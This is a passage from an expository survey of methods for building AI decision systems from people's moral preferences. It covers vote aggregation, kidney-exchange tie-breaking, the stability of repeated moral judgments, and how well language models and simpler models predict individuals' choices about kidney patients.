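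Averaging removes one fault of the Borda count. Adding two remote charities to that example changed the Borda winner from A to C, but with a single summary score, extra options cannot change the order of A and C. Noothigattu and colleagues proved this kind of stability for their system.

They then compared the summary model with a Borda vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two methods chose the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure only how much was lost by averaging the models, not how accurately the system represents people. The researchers could not check the winners against the voters' real preferences, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose in a new dilemma. Any errors in the individual models would have been present in both methods.

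### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave survey answers a much smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that allows the most transplants. Often several sets reach that maximum, so something has to break the tie.

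The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the attribute most often named as one to consider, with 80 mentions on that list and 10 on the other, though the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9) came next. Moral Machine users, by contrast, had no say in whether a victim's sex or profession should be a feature.

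Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Everyone judged all 28 pairs. Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley-Terry model to all 8,092 answers, with a separate score for each patient.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major illness | Score |
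| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

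These scores predict choices. The chance that a random respondent picks the first patient over the second is 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81%. This doesn't mean that saving the first is four times as valuable, as both Freedman and colleagues and Noothigattu and colleagues point out. An algorithm that maximised the total score would make this mistake, saving one patient of the first kind over one of each of the other seven, whose scores add up to only 0.48.

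Freedman and colleagues avoided this because their survey had no questions about saving different numbers of people. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the set of trades with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Without the scores, the rate was roughly the same for every kind of patient, but when the scores were used to break ties, patients of the top kind found a match nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom kind. Nearly all of the change was among pairs with a hard-to-match combination of blood types, such as pairs whose patient has type O.

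When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. Because only the order of the patients mattered, the method is less sensitive to errors in the model, at least where the order is clear.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Respondents saw only two patient ages and had no expert advice on, for example, the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers also think a real exchange should consult patients, donors and surgeons, and the respondents weren't drawn from these groups.

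### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 60% of voters care only about short trips and 40% only about need, with both measured on the same scale. Averaging their weights gives 0.6 for distance and 0.4 for need. If charity X is better by one point on distance and charity Y by one point on need, X wins by 0.6 to 0.4. X wins every time the two advantages are equal, rather than 60% of the time. Y wins only when its advantage on need is more than 1.5 times X's advantage on distance.

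*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* calculates how often that happens. It assumes that everyone within each of two groups thinks alike, and that the options in a case are equally likely to differ in any direction. The minority's share of the disputed cases is then the angle between the average weights and the majority's weights, divided by the angle between the two groups' weights. Here that is 33.7° out of 90°, so 40% of the voters win 37% of the disputes. Under the same formula, the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

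| Angle between the two groups' weights | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90° (each group is indifferent to what the other cares about) | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 34% | 12% |
| 150° (nearly opposite) | 26% | 6% |

This minority would do worse under majority voting than under averaging, so the complaint about averaging applies more strongly to majority voting. If each person's model counts as one vote for the option it scores higher, the 60% win every dispute between two options. With more options, a Borda count can favour a compromise that both groups rank fairly high, but it doesn't guarantee the minority a share of the decisions.

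### Answering strategically

So far everyone has answered honestly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* also treats the survey as a game in which each group reports whatever weights bring the average closest to its true ones. The majority can always get exactly what it wants. In the example above, the 60% could pretend to dislike helping the needy and report (0.75, −0.67) instead of (1, 0). The minority's honest (0, 1) then cancels out:

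0.6 × (0.75, −0.67) + 0.4 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.45, 0)

The average now gives no weight to need, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't improve its position by changing its answer, so the situation is an equilibrium. The majority wins everything whenever an equilibrium of this kind exists. If the groups are close in size and almost opposed, no such equilibrium exists, and each side always has a reason to change its answers again. Group members can adjust their answers this way without conspiring, as long as they know how large the groups are and which way the average is moving.

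The analysis lets people report weights directly, and nobody has shown that Moral Machine users answered strategically. They had little reason to, since they were playing with dilemmas on a website, but the incentive would be stronger if people knew their answers would set a policy. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the swap-dominance result to other definitions of dominance, also says that nobody should gain by lying or by voting several times. Repeat voting is especially hard to prevent on a public website.

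Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes an individual's reason to lie. But in the example the medians are 1 and 0, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following their preferences also removes the reason to lie, because anyone's answers may decide the matter, and it gives a 40% minority a 40% chance of being chosen. Economists have long found this method unattractive because it leaves so much to luck and ignores everyone else. If the draw happens only once, it could also leave a small minority in charge of every later decision.

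### Voting when the models make mistakes

An organisation with a few dozen voters and some time can skip the averaging and hold a vote among the individual models, as in Pittsburgh. It then has to choose a voting rule. Kahng and colleagues looked for one that gives the same result on the models' predictions as on people's true rankings.

They assumed that each model's ranking is a noisy copy of the person's true ranking, and that each pair of options a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely by a constant factor. They then proved that the vote tolerates such errors, as Procaccia describes informally. If the gap between two options' average Borda scores is wide enough, the chance that noise reverses their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

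Rules that follow head-to-head majorities have no such protection. Suppose 100 people each rank 40 options. 55 of them rank X first and Y second, and the other 45 rank Y first and X last, so X beats Y by 55 to 45. If each person's model puts neighbouring options in the right order 80% of the time, 11 of the 55 models that should rank X above Y will reverse them. Almost none of the other 45 will, because X and Y are so far apart in those rankings, so Y wins by about 56 to 44.

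Under Borda, Y wins easily with or without the noise, so the result is robust in the sense that errors in the models don't change it. Someone who thinks the majority's favourite should win would say that Borda gives the wrong result in both cases.

Kahng and colleagues also simulated 100 voters ranking 40 options at nine levels of noise. At the three lowest levels, no pair ever changed places. At the other six, mistakes quickly became rare as the gap between scores widened. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food donation models at about 90%, but the learned models in Lee and colleagues' final test averaged 83%. Even so, the theorem holds for any accuracy above 50% if the gap is large enough.

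More seriously, the proof assumes that each model's errors are independent of the others'. Different people's models can easily make the same errors when they use the same features. A missing feature, such as whether a charity has a refrigerator, skews every model in the same way, and adding voters won't correct this.

### Giving each group its turn

Borda and averaging treat each case separately. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, look at the whole series of decisions. They want any group of 40% of voters who agree every time to approve of at least 40% of the decisions. Without this requirement, a fixed majority of 51% could win all of them.

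One of their rules, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each person an equal budget to spend on decisions. Suppose ten people face ten decisions, and the same six people always disagree with the other four. Each person starts with one unit of money, and each decision costs one unit, which the supporters of the chosen option split equally. The method picks the option that costs each supporter least. The six pay a sixth of a unit each per decision, so they win the first six decisions and run out of money. The four then win the last four, paying a quarter each per decision.

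This method requires the number of decisions in advance, and a food charity doesn't know that number. Sequential Phragmén, an older rule, works without it but gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. Proportional Approval Voting gives the strongest guarantee of the three but requires everyone's preferences in every round before the first decision.

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on simulated voters and on ballots from US elections in California and Colorado. Choosing the most popular option every time gave the highest average satisfaction, but in two of the four simulations it left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost no satisfaction. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly. On the election data, Proportional Approval Voting did this while keeping average satisfaction high.

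They also used the Moral Machine data to train one model per country, let these models vote on new dilemmas, and compared the results with those of a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country. The proportional rules gave much fairer results unless the countries already had very similar preferences. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that proportional voting could avoid the problem with averaging. But the voters in this test were countries, so a minority within a country had already lost its influence when the researchers trained that country's model. The researchers also measured satisfaction by the models' preferences and did not check the results with any people.

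Taking turns suits some decisions better than others. If one carload of bread goes to the nearest charity and the next to the neediest, the people who favor each rule get something they value. But suppose a car spares the pedestrians in one crash and the passengers in an identical one because it was the minority's turn. The people harmed could fairly object that identical cases should be treated the same way. Patients waiting for a kidney could make the same objection if turns decided who received one.

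### Direction without strength

All these methods start from comparisons, which record a person's preferred option but not how strongly they prefer it. Someone who barely prefers X and someone who would be devastated by Y both answer "X".

Random variation in people's answers provides some of the missing information, since people with a weak preference switch sides more often. If one person answered the same question many times, a Bradley-Terry model could estimate the strength of the preference from the proportion of each answer. The model would have to assume that people with equally strong preferences answer equally consistently.

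Much of this information is lost when researchers pool the answers. Suppose people value each option between 0 and 1 and choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by β, which measures how reliably people pick what they value more. Suppose also that β is 5, that 60% of people value X at 0.5 and Y at 0, and that the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. The majority then chooses X 92% of the time, and the minority chooses Y 99% of the time. The minority's preference is twice as strong, but its answers are only slightly more consistent. X wins 56% of the pooled comparisons, although its average value is 0.3 and Y's is 0.4.

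Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get for chatbots, which developers commonly train by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Users compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons, then train the chatbot to score highly on that model. The researchers define a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example above, choosing X gives a ratio of 0.4 / 0.3, or 1.33.

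If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method delivers only 40% of what was possible, no matter how many users there are. The bounds for particular methods follow.

| Method | Free choice among the options | Chatbot that must stay close to its original version |
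| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training on a pooled model (equivalent to Borda when the choice is free) | at least about β, and at most proportional to β² | grows at least exponentially with β, and can be unlimited, depending on how developers choose the pairs |
| Nash learning (equivalent to the voting rule "maximal lotteries" when the choice is free) | about β / 2 | about β / 2 |

Nash learning mixes options at random so that no alternative beats the mixture in an average head-to-head comparison. It matches the best possible guarantee in both settings. The standard method does much worse in the second column's setting, which is closer to how developers train chatbots.

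These bounds describe worst cases, and typical results may be far better. Gölz and colleagues also assume that one person's satisfaction can offset another's, so a method with low distortion may still sacrifice a minority if that raises the average. Still, the bounds are a reason to keep a separate model for each person where possible. Freedman and colleagues could have done this, since they had 28 answers from each respondent, but they pooled the answers.

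### Whether a website is the right place to ask

Another objection is that answers to crowdsourced dilemmas should not set policy, however they are combined. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* cites Conitzer and his co-authors for the view that participation depends on context and locality, and that both are lost when researchers put moral dilemmas to a worldwide crowd. It also cites a Swiss study whose participants' preferences about self-driving cars differed from those of people in other countries.

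Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that Moral Machine users may know little about the subject or rush their answers. They also acknowledge that the dilemmas include contentious features such as gender and profession but omit the probability and severity of injuries, which a real car would have to estimate. They attribute at least some of these faults to their "proof-of-concept" rather than to the approach itself, and cite the Pittsburgh project as a version with informed voters who gave many more answers. They would use the vote only when a car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it, and they would add ethical principles over time.

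This is a reasonable reply to complaints about the data. Better-informed voters could answer more questions about better features, and the four steps would stay the same. It is less convincing about averaging, because the minority in the calculation above loses out even when the model has everyone's weights right. The researchers also hope that errors will cancel out, but they won't when many people share the same misunderstanding. If most users imagine that every collision kills, adding a million more of them would make the average more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake.

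## Experiments on the stability and prediction of moral choices

A model fitted to someone's answers is useful only if the person would give much the same answers again. Most surveys used to build decision systems question each person only once, so they can't show whether the answers are stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking the same people the same questions about kidney patients repeatedly over two weeks.

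### The same patients, day after day

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants completed ten sessions, five a week. In each session they saw 60 pairs of invented patients and chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. Patients in the first study differed in the decades of life they would gain, their number of child dependants, how much alcohol they drank before diagnosis, and their past serious crimes. In the second study they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, the hours a week they could work after the transplant, and obesity.

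Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second, so someone who finished the second study judged each of them 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to divide people. In one of the pairs meant to divide people, patient A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years, could work 20 hours and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese.

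Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of times a person made their more frequent choice when a question was repeated. Someone who chose A eight times out of ten would score 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. They analysed only people who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

| Repeated pair | Choices that went to the more popular patient | Average stability |
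| --- | --- | --- |
| First study, three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| First study, hard pairs | 92%, 92%, 59% | 95%, 94%, 90% |
| Second study, three easy pairs | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Second study, hard pairs | 63%, 53%, 72% | 86%, 86%, 88% |

Individuals' consistency on the hard pairs in the second study ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time. After each choice, a window let participants confirm it or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so careless clicks probably explain little of the inconsistency.

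Other experiments have found similar rates. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with eight features and 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used six stories and asked 288 people twice, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five. Between 8% and 20% moved from one side of the scale to the other, depending on the story.

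### Which answers people reverse

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and used it to score the patients. On the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when their own model gave the two patients similar scores, as a random utility model would predict. The rank correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54.

People were 99% stable on one easy pair that differed in all five features, as the hard pairs did, so the number of differences did not seem to cause the instability. Rushing did not cause the reversals either, since answers on the hard pairs that went against a person's usual choice took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer on average. In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues also found lower stability on harder pairs, among people who answered slowly, and among people whose fitted models spread importance over many features.

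Neither study asked people how confident they were. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer by recording how strongly people preferred one option to another, although the options were chatbot replies. Ten people judged pairs of replies, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same reply 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better. These percentages are rough because there were only 75 comparisons in total.

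An organisation can't solve the problem of inconsistent answers by asking only easy questions. If one patient is better on nearly every criterion, the choice reveals almost nothing about how many years of waiting should offset ten years of life. Close calls do reveal this trade-off, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that people answer them least consistently.

### How accurate a model can be

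Inconsistent answers limit how well any model can predict them. Suppose a person facing a particular pair chooses A with probability p, where p is at least one half, and each answer is an independent draw. A model can do no better than predict A every time, which will be right in a share p of cases. Two answers to the same question match if both are A or both are B, so the probability r of a repeated answer is

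r = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If a person repeats their answer to a question 85% of the time, the probability that they give their more common answer is (1 + √0.7) / 2, or about 0.92. No model can then predict their answer to that question correctly more than about 92% of the time.

The stability scores in the table estimate p itself, so they need no conversion. If someone's stability on a pair is 86%, the ceiling on prediction accuracy for that pair is also 86%, but they would give the same answer on two occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Treating the 86% as a repeat rate would wrongly put the ceiling at 92%.

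Even the correct figure is slightly too high. When a question is presented a limited number of times, one answer will usually come out ahead by chance, so a person who tossed a coin 20 times would seem about 59% stable on average. Averaging repeat rates over different questions also inflates the ceiling. If people always repeated their answers to half the questions and tossed a coin on the rest, the average repeat rate would be 75%. The formula would then give a ceiling of 85%, but the best possible model would be right only 75% of the time. The chatbot study's overall repeat rate of 68% therefore implies a ceiling of at most 80%.

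Held-out accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants would repeat their own answers. The learned models in Pittsburgh predicted 83% of participants' answers on average. If participants would have repeated 75% of their answers, the highest possible accuracy was at most 85%, and better modelling could have improved predictions very little. If they would have repeated 95%, the highest possible accuracy could have been as much as 97%, and the models failed to capture some predictable part of participants' choices.

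A model whose accuracy reaches the ceiling can have the person's preferences exactly right and miss only when the person departs from their usual choice. Asking the same question several times helps to identify that choice. If the person makes it with probability p = 0.86, the majority of three answers matches it 95% of the time. This gives cleaner data for fitting, but a single future answer remains just as unpredictable.

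When many people vote, random reversals partly cancel out. If 54% of people usually prefer A and everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, A still gets about 53% of the votes. But if A's supporters give their usual answer only 80% of the time and B's supporters always do, A gets only 43% and loses. Pooling answers can therefore overturn a narrow majority if its members find the choice harder than their opponents do.

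### Random error and real changes of mind

The ceiling depends on answers varying at random around a fixed preference. Suppose someone chooses A throughout the first week and B throughout the second. Their stability is 50%, the same as for coin tosses, yet a model refitted after the first week could predict every later answer. An organisation should average out random error, but if someone has changed their mind for a good reason, averaging their old and new answers would misrepresent them.

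Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement arises because a model fitted to one session's answers is imprecise. To measure this, the researchers simulated a person who always followed the same rule, and the simulated person's session models agreed on 88% to 89% of pairs. They concluded that real participants were changing how they decided.

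The conclusion doesn't follow from this gap alone, because the simulated person never made a mistake. Someone with fixed weights who sometimes answered at random would also produce session models that agreed less. The researchers could test for this by giving the simulated person a realistic error rate.

They were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with one another. Models of different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs. But they fitted those models to all of each person's sessions, and compared each person with themselves using models fitted to single sessions. The extra data made the models of different people more precise, so the comparison probably understates how consistent each person was.

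Keswani and colleagues provide stronger evidence of real change. Agreement between a person's session models fell as the time between the sessions grew. If the differences were purely random error, models from sessions two weeks apart would agree as much as models from sessions two days apart. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. For people whose answers and session models were both unstable, the models' error rate was 5% to 16% higher and rose over time.

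Even a lasting change in someone's answers may not deserve to count. Someone who stops considering obesity after 180 questions may have concluded that it is unfair to do so, or may simply be bored, and the answers would be the same either way. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compares sacrificial dilemmas with questionnaires about moral principles. The shifts in judgment were not easily explained by people changing their minds in light of reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see no problem with people revising their judgments for reasons, but they worry when someone gives incompatible verdicts on the same act without learning anything new, because at least one of the verdicts must be wrong.

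Economists face the same difficulty with choices about risk. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) warns that data can fail a test of stability either because preferences changed or because the test was based on a wrong assumption about noise. In one dataset, preferences looked largely stable when the researchers used only part of the information and largely unstable when they used more. They also found that, if preferences are stable, asking people to value options gives more precise measurements than asking them to choose between them. Comparisons may therefore not always be the better kind of question, though this evidence comes from gambles and may not apply to moral trade-offs.

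A third possibility is that the person has no preference between the two patients and picks either. Boerstler and colleagues note that such a person's strategy could be stable even though their answers change. Researchers have built formal models of this kind of indecision. The result still matters to the patients, so someone has to decide what a system should do when the people it learned from have no preference.

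### Models with a separate rule for each feature

Some errors that look random may come from fitting the wrong formula. A linear model gives a patient's first child the same weight as the second, but a person may care only whether the patient has any children. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can learn such rules.

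The model works in two steps. First, it converts each feature's value into points using a rule learned from the person's answers. The rule may be a straight line, a threshold or a curve that flattens out, provided it only ever rises or only ever falls. Second, the model compares the two totals. In its probabilistic version,

P(x preferred to y) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ)] )

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, hᵢ is the rule for that feature, and σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. A linear model is the special case in which every hᵢ multiplies the value by a weight. For someone who only asks whether a patient has dependants, h could give 0 points for none and 1 point for either one or two, which no single weight can do. A second version of the model drops the probabilities and picks the patient with more points.

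Cousins and colleagues proved that this form follows from a few requirements on choices. For example, the order in which the patients appear must make no difference, and the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C must determine the probability of choosing A over C. They also let one feature change the rules for the others, so that years of life gained might count only for patients without dependants.

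They tested the model on Boerstler and colleagues' data, using 15 people from the first study and 40 from the second, and on five simulated decision makers who each answered 1,000 comparisons. The simulated ones followed rules of thumb that people had described in interviews:

- The first gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependants, and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, then added random noise to the difference.
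- The second chose a patient with dependants over one without, and settled ties by years gained and then by waiting time.
- The third added up points for dependants, a long wait and years gained, with each extra year of life counting for less.
- The fourth looked first at years gained, in broad bands, then at dependants and then at waiting time.
- The fifth counted the features on which each patient was better.

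The researchers fitted each model to 70% of a person's answers, measured its accuracy on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned rule for each feature (probabilistic version) | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Smooth curve for each feature | 87% | 84% | 88% |
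| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the new model gained at most one percentage point over the linear one. It gained four points on simulated decision makers, which the researchers had built around thresholds and similar rules, so it can recover such rules when they exist. Real people may use them less strictly. In the first study, each feature also had only three possible values, so a threshold and a straight line often led to the same choice.

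The new model did not beat the linear model or the neural network on the fifth simulated decision maker, probably because that decision maker counts wins and ignores how far ahead a patient is, while the model subtracts one patient's points from the other's. In the model, if going from zero to one dependant and from one to two are each worth a point, going from zero to two must be worth two points, whereas the fifth decision maker would count it as one.

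Noise also limits the models' accuracy. The first simulated decision maker chooses at random when the options' points are tied, and picks an option with a one-point lead only 84% of the time. The new model predicts this decision maker's choices with 76% accuracy, against 74% for the linear model, and may therefore be close to the best possible score. No comparable ceiling is available for the real participants, because Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated pairs from the data, and the remaining random pairs were probably easier on average than the hard repeated ones.

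Two models can predict survey answers about equally well and still disagree about patients unlike those in the survey. According to the new model for one participant in the first study, any number of dependants counted about equally, and life gained mattered only for patients with none. This model predicted 78% of the participant's answers and the linear model 76%, a difference well within the variation between splits. But patients in that survey had at most two dependants. For a patient with five, the linear model would add credit for each one, while the new model would add none after the first. A person could look at the two rules and say which was right, as participants did with their models in Pittsburgh. Cousins and colleagues did not show participants the learned rules, so they have not yet shown that the rules match how these people think.

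### Language models as substitutes for people

People are slow to survey and sometimes contradict themselves, so an organisation might ask a language model instead. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers to kidney dilemmas from earlier studies with those of nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since overtaken all nine, so the priorities below may no longer hold.

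When patients differed only in age or drinking, the language models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less reliable on dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer. Differences were larger when features conflicted. When ranking the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey, people gave age more weight than drinking, but a bad enough record on other features could outweigh youth. The two DeepSeek models ranked every younger patient above every older one, and Llama 3.3 ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the human order at the standard setting.

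When given Boerstler and colleagues' repeated pairs of patients, the language models agreed with people on the easy ones, where a substitute for human judgment is least needed. On several of the hard ones, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years gained and hours of work, and less to waiting time and obesity.

Some of the language models' choices also depended on the order of the patients or the questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five of 14 pairs when the researchers described patient B first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's changed in six when they asked the questions in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices did not change in either test.

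Across the 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each language model's repeated answers. This difference matters if the model is supposed to represent a population, because 100 runs would give near-unanimous answers where people disagree. It would matter less in a substitute for one person, since most individuals are also fairly consistent. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most of the dilemmas, but the language models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or a request for more information made little difference.

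Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models, training them on 30 answers from each of 132 people and testing them on each person's other ten. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from 58% to 77% accuracy. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 78%.

Fine-tuning also made the language models choose the coin flip more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A model can therefore choose the coin flip about as often as people do without learning what makes them hesitate.

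Showing a large language model 20 of one person's answers and asking it to predict the other 20 worked worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, while GPT-4o's fell from 61% to 57%. When small models were fitted separately to each person's 20 answers, a decision tree reached 77% and a neural network 82%. In these tests, the language models needed human answers to become useful, and much simpler models used those answers at least as well.

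### From invented patients to real ones

All of these experiments used members of the public who had nothing at stake. Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors or kidney patients might be more or less unstable, and for different reasons. A surgeon may have settled views on trade-offs that a layperson has never considered, but may also hesitate more after meeting the patients. Many participants also dropped out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions. Those who stayed may be more consistent, or more used to answering quickly, than those who left.

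The descriptions of invented patients leave out much of what decides a real allocation, including medical compatibility, transport and the law. They also include facts that a real policy might forbid anyone to consider. Participants who gave weight to past crimes did so because the researchers had listed them, so their choices are poor evidence that the public wants hospitals to check criminal records.

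The experiments are better evidence about the method, because participants had the same information every time and many still changed their answers to hard questions. A single session is therefore a weak basis for a policy on such questions. Boerstler and colleagues accept that one session may be enough when the answers are clear or the stakes are low. For decisions such as who gets a kidney, they recommend asking the same people again on another day. A hospital could do this with its own surgeons and patients. Participants took about nine seconds per repeated pair, so six repeated pairs would add about a minute to each session.

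## Interviews with people who make the choices and people who build the models

The repeated-question experiments recorded which patient people chose but not why. Some of the same researchers also interviewed people about their reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) describe interviewing 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific and did not require any experience of kidney disease.

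Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewer asked which facts about a patient should count and which should not, then showed three pairs of patients and asked the participant to think aloud while choosing.

During the interview, a short program built the first pair of patients from two features the participant had called relevant. Someone who cared about dependants and waiting time might see one patient who had three dependants and had waited one year, and another who had no dependants and had waited seven years. Everyone saw the same second and third pairs, which came from the hard cases Boerstler and colleagues had used.

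| Feature | Second pair, A | Second pair, B | Third pair, A | Third pair, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Dependants | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |

In the second pair, 14 of the 20 participants gave the kidney to patient A, and in the third, 12 did. Participants who chose the same patient often had different reasons. In the third pair, one participant chose A mainly because A had a dependant. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer.

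### Rules that a weighted sum cannot follow

Half of the participants used a threshold or some other rule that a single weight per feature can't express. Four of them counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewer had told them that patients survive on dialysis for that long on average.

Suppose someone with this rule compares a patient who has waited 4 years and would gain 10 years of life with one who has waited 1 year and would gain 12. Neither has waited five years, so the person ignores the wait and picks the patient who would gain 12. The person then compares a patient who has waited 7 years and would gain 10 with one who has waited 4 and would gain 12. The 7-year wait counts, so the person picks the patient who would gain 10. In both pairs, one patient has waited three years longer and would gain two years less than the other. A linear score ranks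 the patients using only those differences, so it must rank the longer-waiting patient higher in both pairs or in neither.

Features that matter only in combination cause the same problem. Two participants said that a patient's children should count only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. If two patients were both 35, a person with this rule might choose a parent who would gain 10 years over a childless patient who would gain 14. If both patients were 60 and nothing else changed, the same person would choose the childless one. A linear model must make the same choice at 35 and at 60, because the patients in each pair are the same age and so age does not affect the difference between their scores.

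The model by Cousins and colleagues can learn both of these rules if it lets a patient's age change how dependants count. It can't learn the rule of a participant who put years of life first and considered dependants only when the patients were close on years (say, within five).

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 16 | 1 |
| Z | 12 | 2 |

X and Y are close, so Y wins on dependants. Y and Z are also close, so Z wins on dependants. But X and Z are eight years apart, so X wins. No formula that gives each patient one score can put Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z.

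A hospital might not want a system that reproduces this rule, because the winner among the three would depend on which two the system compared first. The participant might not want it either after seeing that their choices form a circle. Such cases may be uncommon, because linear models predicted real people's answers well in Cousins and colleagues' tests.

Most participants said that weighting features and adding them up best described their own thinking. When the interviewer asked for the weights, they could say only which features mattered more. Keswani and colleagues put limited trust in these self-descriptions, because many people confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The reasons people gave while choosing were more informative than their self-descriptions.

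### One weight, several reasons

A linear model can have the right weight for a feature without recording why the feature matters. Participants who wanted waiting time to count gave three reasons: a long wait makes the transplant more urgent, it means more years of suffering on dialysis, and it is fair to serve people in order. These reasons support the same choice in most pairs of patients. But if a patient joined the list seven years ago and started dialysis only last year, serving people in order means counting all seven years, while suffering on dialysis is a reason to count only the time since last year.

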